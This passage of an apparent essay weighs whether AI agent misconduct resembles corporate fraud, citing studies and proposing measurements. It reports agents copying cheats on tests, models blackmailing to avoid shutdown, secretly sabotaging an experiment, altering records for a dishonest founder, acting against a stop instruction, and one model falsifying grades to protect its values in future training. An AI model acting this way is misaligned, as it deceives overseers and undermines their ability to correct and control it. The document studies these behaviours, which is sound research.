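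Some familiar remedies worked. When agents saw six teammates' work, including one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. Rejecting cheats also gave less protection than a manager might expect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

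Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. This is like testing a Volkswagen on the road, where its software can't recognise the test. The model's developer may also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one good result doesn't show that a developer has solved the problem.

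### From blackmail to false labels

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests called "Agentic Misalignment". In the best-known one, an AI agent learns from a fictional company's emails that a man there plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept them running. This looked like strong evidence for the distinctness view, because the AI seemed to be protecting itself and no human benefited.

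Claude's later behaviour weakens that evidence. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released about five months later, has done so in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer post with the same title, trace the problem mostly to a gap in training. Claude had learned to behave well in conversations, but almost none of its safety training involved using tools as an agent. It seems to have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters it had read about. In a similar test, Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a different name.

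The developer found the fault, explained it and removed the symptom within months, as the continuity view would predict. But the remedy has no close equivalent for companies, because nobody can retrain an executive on thousands of stories written to teach honesty.

A perfect score on a known test may also hide a problem. Training a Claude model on examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the test only reduced its misconduct from 22% to 15%, while adding explanations of why the behaviour was good reduced it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The later models' good scores are better evidence because those models weren't trained on such situations. Even so, Anthropic says its methods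 can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

More recent tests have found other kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional company founder is closing his start-up and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to protect him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This fits the continuity view well, since the AI helps a dishonest person as an obliging accountant might. It also shows how AI could help with a power grab. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's lawyer and investors, although he had told it to stop.

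In another invented setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to report on itself. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Most of the other models never sabotaged it secretly, though many openly blocked or changed it without permission. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behaviour may not reliably predict what it would do elsewhere.

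The result that best fits the distinctness view comes from asking models to grade other models. Lynch and colleagues showed them records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, for instance to help run a system for monitoring citizens. The graders had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always "no". When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 74% of the time. When they said a "yes" would be used that way instead, it was wrong only 3% of the time.

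Opus 4.8 apparently falsified its answers to preserve certain values in future models, and some of its written reasoning referred to protecting future versions of itself. Falsifying them was entrenchment on a small scale, because the model used its influence over training to make those values harder to remove. It also went against the developer's instructions.

Yet people have also given false answers out of mercy, because they disliked what would follow from true ones. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries sometimes valued much more expensive goods at 39 shillings. Clearer instructions reduced the models' wrong answers. A stricter definition of following instructions cut them from 86% to 7% for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, mostly because it declined to answer instead. Letting models decline openly also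 helped, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong answer 17% of the time.

All these tests have another weakness as evidence, which is that a determined search for misbehaviour may succeed whichever view is right. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for situations in which models would misbehave, and adjusted those situations along the way. If such a search has a 95% chance of finding something alarming on the distinctness view and a 90% chance on the continuity view, a success raises the probability of the distinctness view from 50% to only 51%. Comparing the same model under two conditions is more informative. Opus 4.8 changed its answers when only the consequences changed, and that difference is harder to attribute to the search.

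### How much do people get away with?

Undetected misconduct by AI would be less of a break with the past if companies already get away with most of theirs. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely.

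Suppose this extra scrutiny exposes old frauds at 30 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes them at 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it, and less if the extra scrutiny also missed some. The real data also gave an estimate of about one-third, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues conclude that in an average year about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud, which mostly means misleading investors. They count alleged frauds, because companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

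In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, traced who exposed 216 cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators other than the financial authorities 13%, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police such fraud, exposed only 7%.

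If one-third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, fraud at a fully automated company would come to light about 27% of the time instead of 33%, assuming everyone else caught as much as before. Detection would fall, but most of it would remain. The real loss could be larger, because journalists and regulators often rely on people inside a company, and Dyck and colleagues can't rule out that employees secretly tipped off some of the others who exposed fraud. It could also be smaller if AI systems reported misconduct or made it easier for auditors to find.

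Replacing employees would also remove witnesses who already have good reasons to stay silent. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Rewards encourage employees to speak up. They exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI agent that reports misconduct has no salary to lose, but someone could retrain it or switch it off.

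Whether AI agents misbehave more often than companies depends on what we count. Each year 10% of companies commit fraud, while Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions, but the first rate is per company and the second is per decision. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each make 20 decisions a day for 250 days a year. They make 50 million decisions a year, so one fraud every ten years is one in 500 million decisions. On this count the agents appear to misbehave over 10,000 times as often as people, but a blocked action may be trivial and a fraud may cost investors billions. A fair comparison would test people and agents for the same kind of misconduct, on the same task, with the same chance of getting caught.

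### What people could measure now

The prediction about staff is the easiest to start checking. Companies publish their revenue and usually the size of their workforce, so anyone can calculate their employees per million dollars of revenue. Governments could publish similar figures for force, such as how many people operate and maintain each armed drone. But a low number isn't enough to show a danger of takeover. WhatsApp had about 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, and it posed no such danger.

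Measuring how long an organisation can keep running when its staff stop work would be more informative. A ministry could send one department home for a week and see which services continue. Researchers could also record whether strikes still win concessions as the workforce shrinks. If they do, workers still have bargaining power, perhaps because the few who remain are hard to replace. If strikes start to fail at heavily automated organisations while those organisations grow, that would be good evidence for the distinctness view.

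To measure correction lags, developers would need to record when each incident began, when somebody noticed it and when it was effectively stopped. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

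The log has to include incidents that are still going on. Suppose a developer stops three incidents after 2, 4 and 9 days, and two others are still going on after 60 days. The average for the finished incidents is 5 days, but the average for all five is at least 27. A rising lag would favour the distinctness view, though even a constant lag could become dangerous if the agents' power grew fast enough in the meantime.

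Developers could also estimate how much misconduct they miss by picking a random 1% of their agents' work for intensive human review and comparing the result with what ordinary monitoring finds in the rest. The collapse of Arthur Andersen accidentally made a similar comparison possible for corporate fraud. If the reviewers found three times as many violations per task, ordinary monitoring would be catching at most a third of violations. Independent reviewers could also record who, if anyone, stood to gain from each violation. They could classify each case twice, a year apart and without looking at their earlier answers, as Dyck and colleagues did with their fraud cases.

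Refusal rates are harder to measure well. The dice and tax experiments gave people and AI models the same dishonest instructions, but the stakes were small and the models are now old. New versions could use current models and offer people enough money to tempt them. They should also test agents in groups, since Vaid's results show that a model that nearly always follows a rule when alone may nearly always break it after seeing a teammate do so. Copies of one model may all refuse or all obey, so researchers would have to publish how the refusals cluster as well as how many there are.

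There is little evidence so far on whether AI agents coordinate across owners, but an experiment could test for it. Researchers could assign agents from several developers to owners with conflicting interests, let the agents communicate, and give them chances to help one another at every owner's expense, such as by hiding one another's mistakes. The continuity view allows for some of this, because employees of rival companies occasionally do one another favours. If the agents helped one another regularly and without any reward, that would be much harder to explain on the continuity view.

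Before anyone collects these figures, defenders of each view could write down how likely they think a particular result is, such as the typical correction lag doubling by the end of 2028. Vaid recorded predictions in a similar way before each experiment. If both sides give the same probability, the result won't help decide between them, and researchers should look for one on which they disagree.
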